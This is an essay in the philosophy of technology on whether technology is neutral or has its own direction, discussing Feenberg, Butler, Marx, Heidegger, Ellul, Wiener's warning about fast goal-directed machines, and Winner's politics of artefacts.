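# Is technology a neutral tool or a force with its own direction?

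## The question and the main positions

Philosophers have long disagreed about what kind of thing technology is. Most people, including many engineers, see it as a set of tools that do good or harm depending on who uses them. Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, writing in the middle of the twentieth century, described it as a force that remakes societies largely regardless of what their members want. In *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, Ibo van de Poel (2020) describes a shift among specialists, beginning in roughly the 1980s, towards the view that people make technologies and that the designs reflect their makers' interests and values. A few writers have compared machines with living things. When a technology does harm, the view people hold affects whether they think the users, the designers or the whole course of development should be corrected,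 and whether they think anyone can change that course.

An artefact is a thing that people make for a purpose, from a bridge to a trained AI model, and a car is as ordinary an example as any. The same car can take a patient to hospital or a gang away from a bank. Someone who hears a complaint about cars can therefore reply that it depends how you use them, and the reply is true as far as it goes. It covers the choices of a driver who already has a car and a road. Three questions remain open:

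1. Does the artefact itself carry values? Before anyone drives the car, its maker has settled how well it protects the people inside and how well it protects a pedestrian in front of it.
2. Does technology as a whole have a direction nobody chose? No driver ever decided that shops should move to the edge of town, where people without cars struggle to reach them, yet millions of separate purchases helped to move them there.
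3. Does the single system pursue goals? An old car does nothing about its speed unless the driver moves a pedal. A car with cruise control measures its own speed and adjusts the engine to hold the figure the driver set.

People tend to answer all three together, as though a "yes" about values brought the other two along. It doesn't.

A technology can embody values without having a direction of its own. In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Boaz Miller discusses city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. The design embodies a view about who may use public space, but a council chose the bench and can remove the bars.

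To consider direction on its own, suppose every mill owner in a valley buys a faster loom because the neighbours have bought one. Within a few years hand-weaving has gone, though no owner set out to end it and some regret it. The loom has no goals. A critic may object that a fast loom already favours owners over weavers, so the example does not show direction alone. But competition among the owners would produce the same drift with a machine that favoured nobody.

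A thermostat does little more than pursue a goal, which is to keep a room at whatever temperature someone sets, whether the room is a nursery or a prison cell. We can't infer from its use where technology is heading.

The answers about goals and values connect in one case. The philosopher John Danaher argues that technology would cease to be value-neutral if it developed preferences and values of its own and acted on them. If a system has only simple goals that somebody else set, as a thermostat does, the question of whether it is value-neutral remains open.

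### Instrumentalism and the neutrality of artefacts

Instrumentalism is the view that technology is a means under human control, whose good or bad effects come from its use. In his lecture *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, Andrew Feenberg (2003) treats it as the default view in modern societies, one that most people hold without having thought about it. His example is the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." On this view, a gun serves a bank robber and a police officer equally well, so its purpose must come from whoever holds it.

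Instrumentalists claim both that people control technology and that only people, not artefacts, carry moral or political values. The second claim is called the value-neutrality thesis. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry has pointed out that GPS began with nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) collects these remarks and finds that people assert the thesis much more often than they argue for it. Heyndels adds that developers can use it to disown the results of their work.

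Joseph Pitt (2014), in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, argued that technology is value-neutral. As Miller reconstructs the argument, its first premise is that if artefacts contain values in any non-trivial sense, an observer must be able to find them there. The second is that no observer can. Someone with a blueprint can point to heights, depths and materials, but none of these is a value. It is also unclear whose values an object would contain. Pitt's example is the football stadium at Virginia Tech, which means prestige to the university's president, a step towards a professional career to the players, and all that is good about the place to the students.

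Miller rejects both premises. He argues that values in artefacts often work because people overlook them, as most passers-by overlook the bars on the bench, and that an investigator can often find them. For example, the designers of a computer-game environment meant to teach girls to program stated autonomy and gender equity as guiding values in their design documents. Where no such document exists, Miller proposes a test: an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other good reason. The bench meets this test if the bars are not there to help frail people stand up, which anyone can investigate. Miller answers the stadium example by comparing it to a five-dollar bill, which is money only because people share a belief that it is, but remains money when a few of them disagree.

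Heyndels is not persuaded by Miller's objections, but he also thinks Pitt is wrong. He thinks the mistake is to describe artefacts as merely physical objects. An explanation of what a hammer is has to include what it is for, as well as its mass and shape. Researchers can identify such functions empirically, as biologists routinely do, and some functions involve values.

Heyndels also states the neutrality thesis more precisely than its defenders usually do. Pitt claims that artefacts *cannot* embody values, so a single possible counterexample defeats the thesis. Van de Poel and Peter Kroes had already offered sea dikes as one. A dike's function is to keep people safe from floods, and safety is itself a value, whereas a knife's function, cutting, can be separated from whatever good it serves. Someone who accepts this can still grant that a hammer is neutral. On a weaker thesis, every artefact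 carries conflicting values that cancel out, but Heyndels finds it unclear whether adding up values this way makes sense. The general claim of neutrality therefore fails, and whether an artefact is neutral has to be decided separately for each one, including the car.

### Feenberg's grid

None of this addresses instrumentalism's other claim, that people control technology. Feenberg treats the two claims as independent, so accepting or rejecting each one gives four positions.

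| | Autonomous: people do not decide the next step | Humanly controlled: people can decide the next step |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral:** means and ends are separate | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Value-laden:** means bring ends with them | Substantivism | Critical theory |

The left-hand column rests on the autonomy of technology, the claim that technology as a whole develops by its own logic, largely beyond human choice. In Feenberg's account, people still do the inventing, but he asks whether they are free to decide what comes next or merely follow laws of invention.

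Technological determinism is the claim that technology follows a fixed path, that it determines the shape of society, or both. The second claim can be true without the first, since a society might choose a technology freely and then have to reorganise itself around it. Feenberg's determinists accept both claims and are optimistic about them. He has in mind Marx, on one common reading, and the modernisation theorists of the years after 1945, who thought that technology serves needs common to all human beings. In their view, the car extends the feet and the computer extends the brain, so everyone benefits, and societies adapt. This view is determinist but still counts technology as neutral, because the only value it finds in technology is efficiency, which is compatible with many ideas of a good life.

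Substantivism is the view that technology is both autonomous and value-laden, so that it imposes a way of life. Feenberg explains it by contrasting money with religion. Money seems to serve any purpose its owner has, though Feenberg doubts that it is neutral either, since people who build their lives on it have poor lives. Adopting a religion, by contrast, means adopting one way of living and giving up others. Substantivists think that technology resembles religion, and that a society that adopts it becomes devoted to efficiency and power while its older values give way. Feenberg's main example of a substantivist is Heidegger. Van de Poel instead groups Heidegger and Ellul with technological optimists, because all of them think that technology runs by its own laws and determines what happens to society. "Determinism" in that wider sense covers the whole left-hand column.

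Feenberg offers Japan as a test. In the late nineteenth century, the Meiji government took an instrumentalist approach, importing Western technology to strengthen the country while keeping its traditional values. The technology soon appeared to be undermining those values. Feenberg counts this in favour of determinism, though he admits that scholars still dispute how distinctive Japan has remained. But a substantivist would also have predicted a loss of traditional values. The case is at most evidence against instrumentalism, and does not decide between determinism and substantivism.

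Feenberg's critical theory of technology occupies the remaining cell. He agrees with the substantivists that technologies carry values and with the instrumentalists that people can control them. By control he means decisions like a legislature's to permit or ban private guns, which is a choice between two kinds of society. A gun owner deciding where to point the gun makes no such choice. Feenberg wants more decisions like the legislature's, including decisions about how technologies are designed. He concedes that this hope is "problematic", given how little attention the public pays to such matters.

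Two further positions fit the grid less neatly. Social shaping is the view that social groups and their interests determine which designs succeed and what they mean. It is close to critical theory, since both hold that people make technologies and build values into them. But one can accept social shaping without believing that the public has any control, because the groups that determine a design may be few, rich and hard to vote out.

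Co-evolution is the view that technology and society shape each other and neither determines the other. Van de Poel favours it because he thinks believers in social shaping overestimate how far anyone can steer technology. Technologies become hard to change, which he traces partly to social causes such as complex organisations, economic pressures and the distribution of power. One form of this resistance to change is lock-in, where early adoption makes a technology too advantageous or costly to abandon, whatever its merits. New technologies also have effects nobody could foresee, and they can alter the values by which people judge them. Someone who holds this view cannot choose one column in Feenberg's table permanently. In 1980, David Collingridge described why technology is difficult to control. People can redirect a technology early on, when they know little about its effects, but by the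 time they know the effects they have built too much around it to change it easily.

### Artefacts that act

A larger gap in the grid is that both axes concern technology in general, so it has no place for a single artefact that acts on its own. This gap is easy to miss because "autonomous" can describe either one machine or technology as a whole. An essay on the website of the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank) contrasts ordinary guns, which make killing more likely, with autonomous weapons, which can kill people by themselves. The autonomy of such a weapon does not show whether technology as a whole follows its own laws. A parliament could freely decide, after long debate, to build the weapon and then be unable to stop it. Conversely, an arms race could drive every army towards heavier guns that no government wanted, even if none of those guns could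 fire without a soldier.

Writers often call artefacts "agents", a word with at least three senses. In the weakest, an agent is anything that makes a difference to a system. The French sociologist Bruno Latour used the word this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*. A speed bump is an agent in this sense, but so is a tree that has fallen across the road, which suggests that this kind of agency is too common to do much to settle whether technology is neutral.

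A thing has a tendency only if its make-up pushes events one way rather than another across many users and occasions. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun has such a tendency, because it turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller doubts the evidence. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and to him it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, remembered an intoxicating sense of power and knowing that sooner or later he would pull the trigger. Miller asks which experience is more valid. Both may be accurate, since a tendency may be strong in one setting and weak in another. Records of shootings would measure it better than personal accounts of carrying a gun.

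In the most demanding sense, an agent has goals. The minimal case is a goal-directed system, a single system that adjusts its actions to bring about an outcome, whether or not it has a mind. Thermostats and cruise control qualify. Many philosophers think agency also requires intentions, and they disagree about whether a machine could have them. Christian List argued in 2025 that some AI systems could count as intentional agents, if that is the best way to interpret their observable behaviour. Sven Nyholm prefers to describe machines as tools or collaborators that a human agent directs. Moral agency usually requires still more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that people who call technologies moral agents often mean only that technologies are not neutral. They could defend that claim without the word "agent", since a technology without goals, such as the barred bench, can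 still be non-neutral.

Tendencies matter most to the hybrid view, which holds that technology is partly a tool and partly like a living being. People make and use it, but it also has tendencies of its own. Someone can hold this view without believing that machines want anything or that their course is fixed. In the 1950s, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon made a distinction that suits this view. He distinguished mere utensils, such as hammers, from machines whose own operation helps maintain the conditions they need to keep running.

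## Machines as a species and technology as an autonomous system, 1863 to the 1960s

Almost a century before Simondon, the English writer Samuel Butler compared machines with living things. He read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand, and in June 1863 he wrote to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pen name Cellarius. In that letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, he described machines as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals, and called on readers to destroy every machine. He later expanded the letter into part of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country whose people gave up most of their machinery after reading a treatise on the subject.

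### Butler's argument

Taken together, the letter and the treatise make this argument:

1. Machines vary, and people keep and copy the ones that serve them best, so machines change over the generations as species do.
2. Machines reproduce with human help, as some plants reproduce with the help of insects.
3. People come to depend on machines, so stopping them grows more and more costly.
4. Machines improve far faster than people do.
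5. Machines will therefore end up ruling people, unless people act while they still can.

Butler wrote that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. This fairly describes how machines develop, since makers copy what sells and buyers choose among the results. His example was the pocket watch, which descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and, he thought, might one day drive clocks to extinction. But sheep farmers practise the same kind of selection, and after thousands of years of it sheep can hardly manage without a farmer. Selecting machines for usefulness should produce useful machines. Butler's conclusion follows only if a machine can be useful to each buyer and still harm the buyers as a group, as the faster loom did to the mill owners who regretted it.

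Butler changed his mind about machine reproduction. In the letter he wrote that people would always control the breeding of machines, although a few lines later he allowed that machines might one day develop reproductive organs. The treatise in *Erewhon* argues that they already have them. It compares people, who build steam engines, to the bumblebees that red clover needs to set seed, and notes that nobody takes this need to mean that clover has no reproductive system.

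The comparison shows that a thing can need outside help and still reproduce, but not that people are in the bee's position. A bee collecting nectar does not know it is carrying pollen, whereas a factory owner knows he is ordering a lathe, and a parliament can forbid him to. Clover seed also contains what it takes to grow clover, while the plan of a Victorian steam engine existed in drawings and in engineers' heads, so people could veto every new generation of machines.

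Butler's best point is about dependence, because it gives a reason why people might never use that veto. He expected readers to object that nobody could destroy all machinery, and replied that, if so, people were already in servitude to it. In *Erewhon* he imagined people stripped of all their tools, clothing and mechanical knowledge, and said they would die out within six weeks. He was surely right that people can't do without machines altogether. They can still do without particular machines, though, as the Erewhonians do when they abolish the inventions of the last 271 years. People can also depend on something without serving it, as they do with wheat, and Butler conceded that machines would be at least as badly off without people as people without machines.

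In the treatise, the writer says he fears "none of the existing machines", only the speed at which they are changing. He reasons that conscious beings may have existed for twenty million years, while machines have made most of their progress in the last thousand. He would therefore destroy the most advanced machines now, though he admits they are harmless. This argument for precaution depends on the trend continuing and on people being unable to stop it later. His account of people's dependence on machines supports the second assumption, but his only evidence for the first is the trend itself.

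*Erewhon* also contains an argument about machine consciousness. A flytrap closes on a fly but ignores a raindrop, and a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If such mechanical behaviour already involves a little consciousness, a steam engine may have some too. If it doesn't, then conscious animals descended from things that had none, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones. This is a sound argument that machine consciousness is possible, but it doesn't show how likely it is. Butler's conclusion doesn't depend on machines being conscious, because the potato would count as a goal-directed system whether or not it feels anything, and a machine could displace people without being aware of them.

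It is unclear how much of this Butler believed. When reviewers took the machine chapters as a joke about Darwin, he protested that he admired Darwin and described the chapters as an example of the misuse of analogy. In a later preface, he also recalled writing a second newspaper article about machines from another point of view, which he used for a few pages of the novel. In those pages, a rival philosopher argues that machines are extra limbs, so that a spade is a longer forearm. The same facts about copying, improvement and dependence fit this description equally well, but under it machines are part of their owner rather than a separate species competing with him, however much he depends on them.

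### Marx on machinery and its owners

Butler treated humanity as one party and machines as the other. Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), divided the human side into people who own machines and people who work at them. John Stuart Mill had doubted whether mechanical inventions had lightened anyone's daily toil, and Marx replied that they were never meant to. He argued that employers install machinery to make goods more cheaply, and so to shorten the part of the day in which workers cover their own wages and lengthen the part in which they work unpaid for the employer. Harry Cleaver's study guide to the chapter, *Machinery and Modern Industry*, calls it a paradox of capitalism that machines that reduce the effort needed to make a product end up creating more work.

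In the early nineteenth century the Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms. Marx thought they had attacked the wrong thing, and that workers needed time and experience to tell machinery from "its employment by capital". This sounds like instrumentalism, since it blames the use of the machine. But economists of Marx's day drew the same distinction to dismiss the harm. They argued that machinery as such shortens labour and increases wealth, so the misery around it could not be real or lasting. They also could not imagine machinery being used except by capitalists, so they treated complaints about its use as attacks on progress. Marx compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife was to blame for the cut throat and that abolishing knives would bring back barbarism. The comparison implies that people can condemn the capitalist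 use of machinery without giving up machinery itself.

Some of Marx's evidence concerns why machines were built as well as how they were used. He believed one could write a whole history of inventions made since 1830 purely as weapons against strikes. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, told a royal commission that strikes by engineers in 1851 had led him to introduce self-acting machine tools. He then cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 and made much more money. If Nasmyth's account is accurate, the conflict between owner and worker influenced which machines he built. A workers' cooperative that inherited his workshop could share the profits differently, but it would still have machines that an employer chose because they needed fewer skilled men.

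Scholars disagree about whether Marx was a technological determinist. Those who think he was often cite his 1847 line that the hand-mill gives a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. In 1978 the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a reading of this kind, in which the growth of society's productive powers explains its economic structure. Some passages in *Capital* fit this reading. Marx describes a chain in which each machine prepares the way for the next. Spinning machines made yarn so cheap that hand-loom weavers were at first fully employed and better paid, and their number grew to 800,000 before the power loom ruined them.

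Other passages in *Capital* count against reading Marx as a technological determinist. Marx notes that the steam engine existed from the late seventeenth century but caused no industrial revolution for about a hundred years. New spinning and weaving machines then created the need for a better engine. He also attributes a burst of improvement in the mills to the American Civil War, which cut off Lancashire's cotton. Between 1861 and 1868, the number of spindles rose by about 1.6 million while the number of workers fell by about 50,000. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in 1984 that Marx counted human labour among the productive forces, so a change in those forces need not begin with a machine. *Capital* seems to support the non-determinist reading better. Marx does describe a direction that no single mill owner chose, but he attributes it to competition for profit, which he thought a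 different society could abolish.

He also records government attempts to suppress the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once. The loom appeared in Danzig in the sixteenth century, and by one report the mayor, fearing unemployment, had its inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Leiden's town council banned it after weavers rioted. The Holy Roman Emperor forbade it throughout Germany in 1685, Hamburg's senate had one burnt in public, and Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. Governments could thus refuse a machine for generations, but the Dutch had permitted the loom under conditions in 1661, and German weavers then had to compete with people who used it.

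### Heidegger and the river as a resource

Marx and the economists he mocked agreed that a machine is a means but disagreed about whose ends it serves. Martin Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), thought that calling technology a means was correct but missed what is distinctive about modern technology. He granted that even a jet aircraft is a man-made means to an end. But a correct description can leave out what matters most, as when someone calls a marriage a legal contract.

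To find what is missing, Heidegger asks what a means is and goes back to Aristotle's four causes. A silver chalice owes its existence to the silver, its shape, the rite it will serve and the silversmith. Heidegger holds all four responsible, rather than treating the silversmith as the real cause and the rest as material and plan. Together they let something appear that was not there before, which he calls "revealing". He concludes that every technology is a way in which things appear to people as well as a way of getting things done.

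For Heidegger, modern technology makes things appear as resources. An old windmill turns when the wind blows, but it doesn't store the wind's energy. A mining company treats a district as a coal deposit and stockpiles the coal until somebody needs heat. A wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for centuries and left the river as it was, while a hydroelectric plant turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. If someone objects that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, Heidegger answers that it is one only as a sight that the holiday industry keeps ready for tour groups.

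Heidegger calls things in this condition "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept on call. An airliner on a runway is standing-reserve, and people come close to being so too. He mentions the phrase "human resources" and a forester who walks his grandfather's paths but now works for the paper industry, whether he knows it or not. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the example of holidays taken to "recharge our batteries", which turn even rest into preparation for work. Heidegger calls the whole outlook "Enframing", and it is neither a machine nor an engineer's invention.

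The contrast between windmill and power station is weaker than Heidegger makes it. Millers before industrialization also treated wind and water as things to exploit, and the Romans mined on a large scale. Marx had also explained the move away from wind and water without appealing to a change in how nature appears to people. Wind was unreliable, and water failed in some seasons and tied the mill to the riverbank. James Watt's steam engine ran on coal, could stand in a town, and supplied power on demand. Heidegger would say that an owner who reasons like this already sees nature as a supply of power. He traces this outlook to seventeenth-century physics, which treated nature as forces that one can calculate in advance. He considers the objection that machine technology came later than that physics, but replies that chronology does not settle the matter. It is hard to see what historical evidence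 he would then accept as counting against his view.

Feenberg's label of substantivist fits Heidegger in one respect, since Heidegger holds that nobody controls how things show themselves in a given age. But he also writes that this is "never a fate that compels", and rejects both blind enthusiasm for technology and helpless rebellion against it. He recommends recognizing the outlook for what it is. This won't help a council decide whether to dam a river, and Heidegger didn't intend it to. But he identifies a kind of loss that instrumentalists tend to miss. Even if a dam harms nobody and lights a city, someone may object that people who grow up beside it will know the river only as a power supply.

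### Ellul's autonomous technique

In *The Technological Society* (1964), first published in French in 1954, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most thorough case that technology follows its own logic. Its subject is what Ellul called "technique": all the methods, in every field of human activity, that people have worked out rationally and that are the most efficient available at the time. Technique includes lathes, filing systems, advertising campaigns, vocational aptitude tests and athletes' training plans. Frank Elwell, in *Technique and Control* (2026), emphasises organisations, which use such methods to reach their goals. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, translators have had trouble with the word and have sometimes written "technology". That makes the book sound as if it were mainly about machines.

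In Ellul's account, custom and religion limited the techniques of earlier societies, and a tool could stay in one valley for centuries. He thinks modern technique has escaped those limits, and he lists characteristics that are meant to show how. The arrival of the car in a town that still delivers its goods by horse can illustrate five of them.

**Automatism of choice.** Ellul argues that once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, nobody really chooses between them, just as nobody chooses whether four is greater than three. Suppose a haulier in the town finds that a van does in two hours what his horses do in a day. He may love his horses, but if he keeps them, his rivals will take his customers. The town's engineer compares two layouts for a junction and recommends the one that lets through more vehicles an hour.

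**Self-augmentation.** Technique grows through countless small improvements that no one directs, and each solution brings problems that call for more technique. Vans collide, so the town installs traffic lights. Queues form at the lights, so engineers adjust the timing, then build a ring road, which attracts more traffic. Ellul claims that this growth is irreversible, and that it is geometric because techniques combine with one another. This is partly right. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of techniques more than quadruples the number of possible pairs. But that is still slower than geometric growth, and most pairs are useless.

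One technique makes others necessary. Ellul's historical example is the textile industry, where a faster shuttle created a shortage of yarn, spinning machines then produced too much, and the power loom used up the surplus. Marx had described the later part of this sequence. In the town, vans need paved roads and fuel depots, and soon driving tests, number plates, insurance tables and a court for traffic offences. Most of these are forms of organisation, which is why Ellul wanted a broader word than "machine".

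**Universality** means that technique spreads to every country and every part of life. Towns under very different governments adopt much the same junctions and road signs. Within a town, the car changes where people shop, which schools their children attend, how the police patrol and how families get to funerals.

Ellul called technique autonomous because he thought it was governed by its own standards and not by moral, political or religious judgement. He knew that engineers have consciences, but he argued that a moral objection has no effect until someone translates it into technical terms. An engineer can't use residents' complaint that children used to play in the street, but if they produce a casualty rate or a noise reading, he can design a bypass, which adds to the traffic system.

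These claims support one another. If measurement determines the choice, and every choice creates a need for further techniques in more and more places, it is not obvious where a moral or political objection could change the outcome. In a later book, *The Technological System*, Ellul described technology as an "organism" that depends only on itself and tends to close itself off. Butler had compared machines with many species, whereas Ellul compared technology with a single living whole, and his comparison does not require any machine to be conscious or even to have a goal.

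Ellul dismissed the remedies others proposed. He began his last chapter by calling it vanity to think that anyone could check or guide the technical world. Communists expected technical progress to lead to freedom by itself, and humanists such as Henri Bergson wanted more "soul" to match the new powers. Ellul accused both of failing to understand what they faced. Technicians proposed to calculate human needs scientifically and make those the goal. Ellul objected that such a calculation could include only what is measurable, so it would leave out most of what people had valued about being human.

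### Two objections to Ellul

Critics object that Ellul treats technology as one thing, when vaccination, propaganda and the motor van have little in common and a country can adopt one without the others. Ellul had already argued, in his discussion of what he called "monism", that people can't keep the good techniques and throw out the bad. He also rejected the standard point that a car can carry people or kill them. He argued that running someone over on purpose is a crime and has no bearing on the use of cars. Their real use is the normal one, which brings suburbs and traffic jams as well as journeys.

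That is a good reply to the instrumentalist, but it doesn't show that the package is indivisible, since the town can close its high street to vans and still let ambulances through. Automatism has a deeper problem, because efficiency is always efficiency at something. A junction that passes the most vehicles may also injure the most pedestrians, so somebody has to decide what to count before the choice can be as simple as seeing that four is greater than three. Nasmyth's machine tools were the efficient choice for an employer who wanted fewer skilled men and no more strikes.

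A defender of Ellul can answer that the unity he described lies in a shared habit of accepting only measurable reasons. Whether the council counts vehicles or injuries, it gives no weight to the children's game, which has no number. This is plausible, but it is a smaller claim than Ellul's, because measurable goals can crowd out the others without the next technical step being already fixed.

The other objection is that no observation could prove Ellul wrong. If a country adopts an efficient machine, that confirms his theory, and if it bans the machine, he can call the ban temporary or treat it as a legal and administrative technique. The German ban on the ribbon loom lasted eighty years, but Ellul could count its eventual collapse as support for his theory. The United States stopped landing people on the Moon in 1972, soon after showing that it could, and Ellul could reply that Moon landings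 were not an efficient way to achieve anything. But if people judge which methods were efficient by which ones survived, the claim that efficient methods win is true by definition.

Ellul also makes no predictions of his own that would settle the question, such as that a given country must adopt a given invention by a given date. He repeats, with some horror, forecasts for the year 2000 that American and Soviet scientists gave the magazine *L'Express* in 1960: routine voyages to the Moon, entirely synthetic food, knowledge passed electronically into the brain, and a ban on natural reproduction. None of these had come true by 2000, but their failure does not refute Ellul because the forecasts were the scientists', not his.

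His defenders reply that he was never a strict determinist. In the foreword to the American edition he wrote that things would go as he described if people did not pull themselves together and assert themselves. On this reading he describes a trend across a whole society, as an actuary can forecast next year's road deaths without denying that each driver can brake. The International Jacques Ellul Society reproduces a passage in which particular choices no longer matter much and "a global change in our habits or values" is needed. Langdon Winner also found in Ellul an account of how people drift into arrangements they never examined. The defence clears Ellul of claiming that nothing can be done, although it fits badly with the opening of his last chapter. It doesn't meet the objection about evidence, because a forecast that holds unless enough people change is compatible with any outcome until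 someone specifies how many people must change, and in what way.

A more modest, testable version might be that where organisations compete and one method has a large advantage by a measure they all care about, nearly all of them will adopt it within a few decades, whatever their politics. The ribbon loom would count as a slow confirmation, and a lasting refusal under such competition would count as evidence against the claim. This version applies much less to family life, education or sport, where people often disagree about what the measure should be.

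### Wiener's warning about single machines

Ellul discussed self-correcting machines, quoting the French writer Pierre de Latil on the automatic pilot, in which a deviation from the prescribed course triggers the correction without human analysis. He classed such devices as "techniques of the second degree" but didn't ask what happens if the prescribed course is wrong. He was interested in the whole system and saw a self-correcting machine as one more part of it.

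In May 1960, *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener (1960) disputed the view that a machine cannot endanger its makers because it does only what they put into it. His counterexample was a program for playing draughts (checkers) that improved with practice and, after less than a day of operation, could beat the man who had written it. He had put in the rules and a method of learning, and the program had developed strategies that he had not foreseen.

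Wiener granted that people can in principle understand any machine they build, but he worried about how long it takes them. An engineer who needs a month to work out why a machine did something can't correct a machine that finishes in a minute. People have to notice a mistake and intervene before the damage becomes irreversible. A faster machine can do irreversible damage sooner, while people still take just as long to notice and intervene. Wiener concluded that if people can't step in, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

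His main example was a machine that plans a war by learning from war games. Somebody has to write rules for scoring a victory, and the rules will leave things out. The machine may then find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including the survival of the country it is supposed to serve. He compared this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. The broom has no wishes of its own and is only carrying out the boy's order, in which he didn't specify when it should stop.

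Butler had feared that machines, as a race, would overtake humanity over many generations. Wiener, who mentions him in the article, thought that even a single goal-directed system could be dangerous if it was fast and somebody had stated its purpose badly. His warning is far easier to test than Ellul's theory, because researchers can give a machine a scoring rule, let it run, and compare what it does with what they wanted. Someone who takes the warning seriously can also act on it by examining the purpose before starting the machine, slowing the machine down, or making sure that people can interrupt it.

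Competition can push even a cautious general into using a machine too fast to correct, though nobody has to build one. He could insist on a machine that waits for his approval. But if the enemy's machine acts without waiting, his own staff will tell him that approval takes too long, and he may give way while still doubting the scoring rules. He then faces Wiener's problem because of the kind of competition that ruined Marx's hand-loom weavers. Better scoring rules would make his machine safer, but they would not give him back the time to check its decisions. For that he would need some agreement with the other side.

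## Langdon Winner and the politics of artefacts

In *Autonomous Technology: Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) asked why so many writers had concluded that technology was out of control. He treated the autonomy of technology as a theme to examine, much as a historian might examine the belief in progress. He thought that Ellul and others had noticed something real, but he did not think that machines had acquired a will or that people had lost the ability to choose.

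Winner saw one sign of confusion in the word "technology". In the Webster's dictionary of 1909 it meant the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. By 1961 it meant all the means that a people uses to provide itself with material objects, and Winner thought even this definition was too narrow, because people also applied the word to organisations and methods. A claim about "technology" in that broad sense is hard to check, because the word covers both a lathe and a ministry. Winner was also impatient with social scientists who carefully measured an invention's effects and then announced that mankind must decide whether to use it for good or evil, which he said left mankind "holding the bag".

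Winner used the term "technological drift" for part of what the autonomy theorists had noticed. People introduce new technologies for their own reasons, and the combined effects change society in ways that nobody foresaw or chose. For example, shops moved to the edge of town because millions of people bought cars. Nobody directed that change, but this doesn't show that technology did.

Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for the way people adjust their ends to fit the means they already have. Suppose an electricity company builds a power station to meet a forecast demand, and the demand falls short. The company still has to pay for the station, so it advertises electric heating, and within a few years the region does need the power. Winner described several ways large organisations do this, such as controlling their markets, influencing their regulators and looking for a new mission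 when they have finished the old one. This reverses the order that instrumentalists assume, in which people settle on a purpose and then pick a tool for it. Yet identifiable people make each decision, so a regulator who wanted to stop the company would know whose decisions to challenge.

Most of the public takes no part in such decisions. People accept a new technology because it is convenient and learn later how much it has changed their lives. Winner compared this to sleepwalking, and in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) he argued that "technological somnambulism" describes it better than "technological determinism". The word "somnambulism" implies that people could still wake up. In the last chapter of the 1977 book, he similarly argued that Victor Frankenstein's fault in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* was abandoning his creature as soon as it came to life, without care or guidance.

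Winner also proposed a remedy, which he called epistemological Luddism. A community would disconnect or dismantle a technology for a time to find out how much it depended on the technology and whether it wanted to keep doing so. For example, a town could switch off its traffic lights for a month. If the queues grew longer but the residents liked the quieter streets and kept the lights off for good, that would count against Ellul's view.

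Three years later Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, turned from technology in general to particular bridges, machines and power stations. By "politics" he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He rejected what he called naive technological determinism, but he thought the usual corrective, that only the social and economic system behind a machine matters, went too far. It would let a scholar study a reactor in the same way as a tax, without examining the reactor itself. In 1993 he pressed this complaint harder against sociologists who explain technologies by the groups behind them.

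"Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) makes two claims, which need different evidence. One is that people can settle a political question by how they design or arrange a thing, when they could have done otherwise. The other is that some technologies require, or at least favour, a particular kind of authority, however anyone designs them.

### Designs that settle a political question

Winner took his best-known example from Robert Caro's *The Power Broker* (1974), a biography of Robert Moses, who directed public works in and around New York from the 1920s onwards. Moses built about 200 low overpasses across Long Island's parkways, landscaped roads for pleasure driving. Some had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for buses, which Winner says were twelve feet high. According to Caro, Moses chose the height to keep out buses and the poor and Black New Yorkers who travelled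 on them. This would leave the roads, and the public park at Jones Beach, largely to white car owners. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. If Caro was right, the parkways excluded people even when the drivers using them meant no harm.

In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick's company spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for the foundry at its reaper factory in Chicago. The machines were largely untested, and they made worse castings at a higher cost than the earlier process. But unskilled men could work them, and Cyrus McCormick II was fighting his skilled moulders' union. He wanted to "weed out the bad element among the men". After three years the union was broken and the company abandoned the machines. Winner takes this account from the historian Robert Ozanne.

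Ellul held that once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, nobody really chooses between them. But McCormick paid half a million dollars for the less efficient method. He dropped it once he had beaten the union, so a follower of Ellul could say that efficiency prevailed after a short delay. An instrumentalist can reply, more convincingly here than with the bridges, that McCormick used the machine as a weapon against the union, and that the same machine would have had no such effect in a foundry without one. Still, the instrumentalist has to grant that a machine which needed skilled moulders would have been no use to McCormick.

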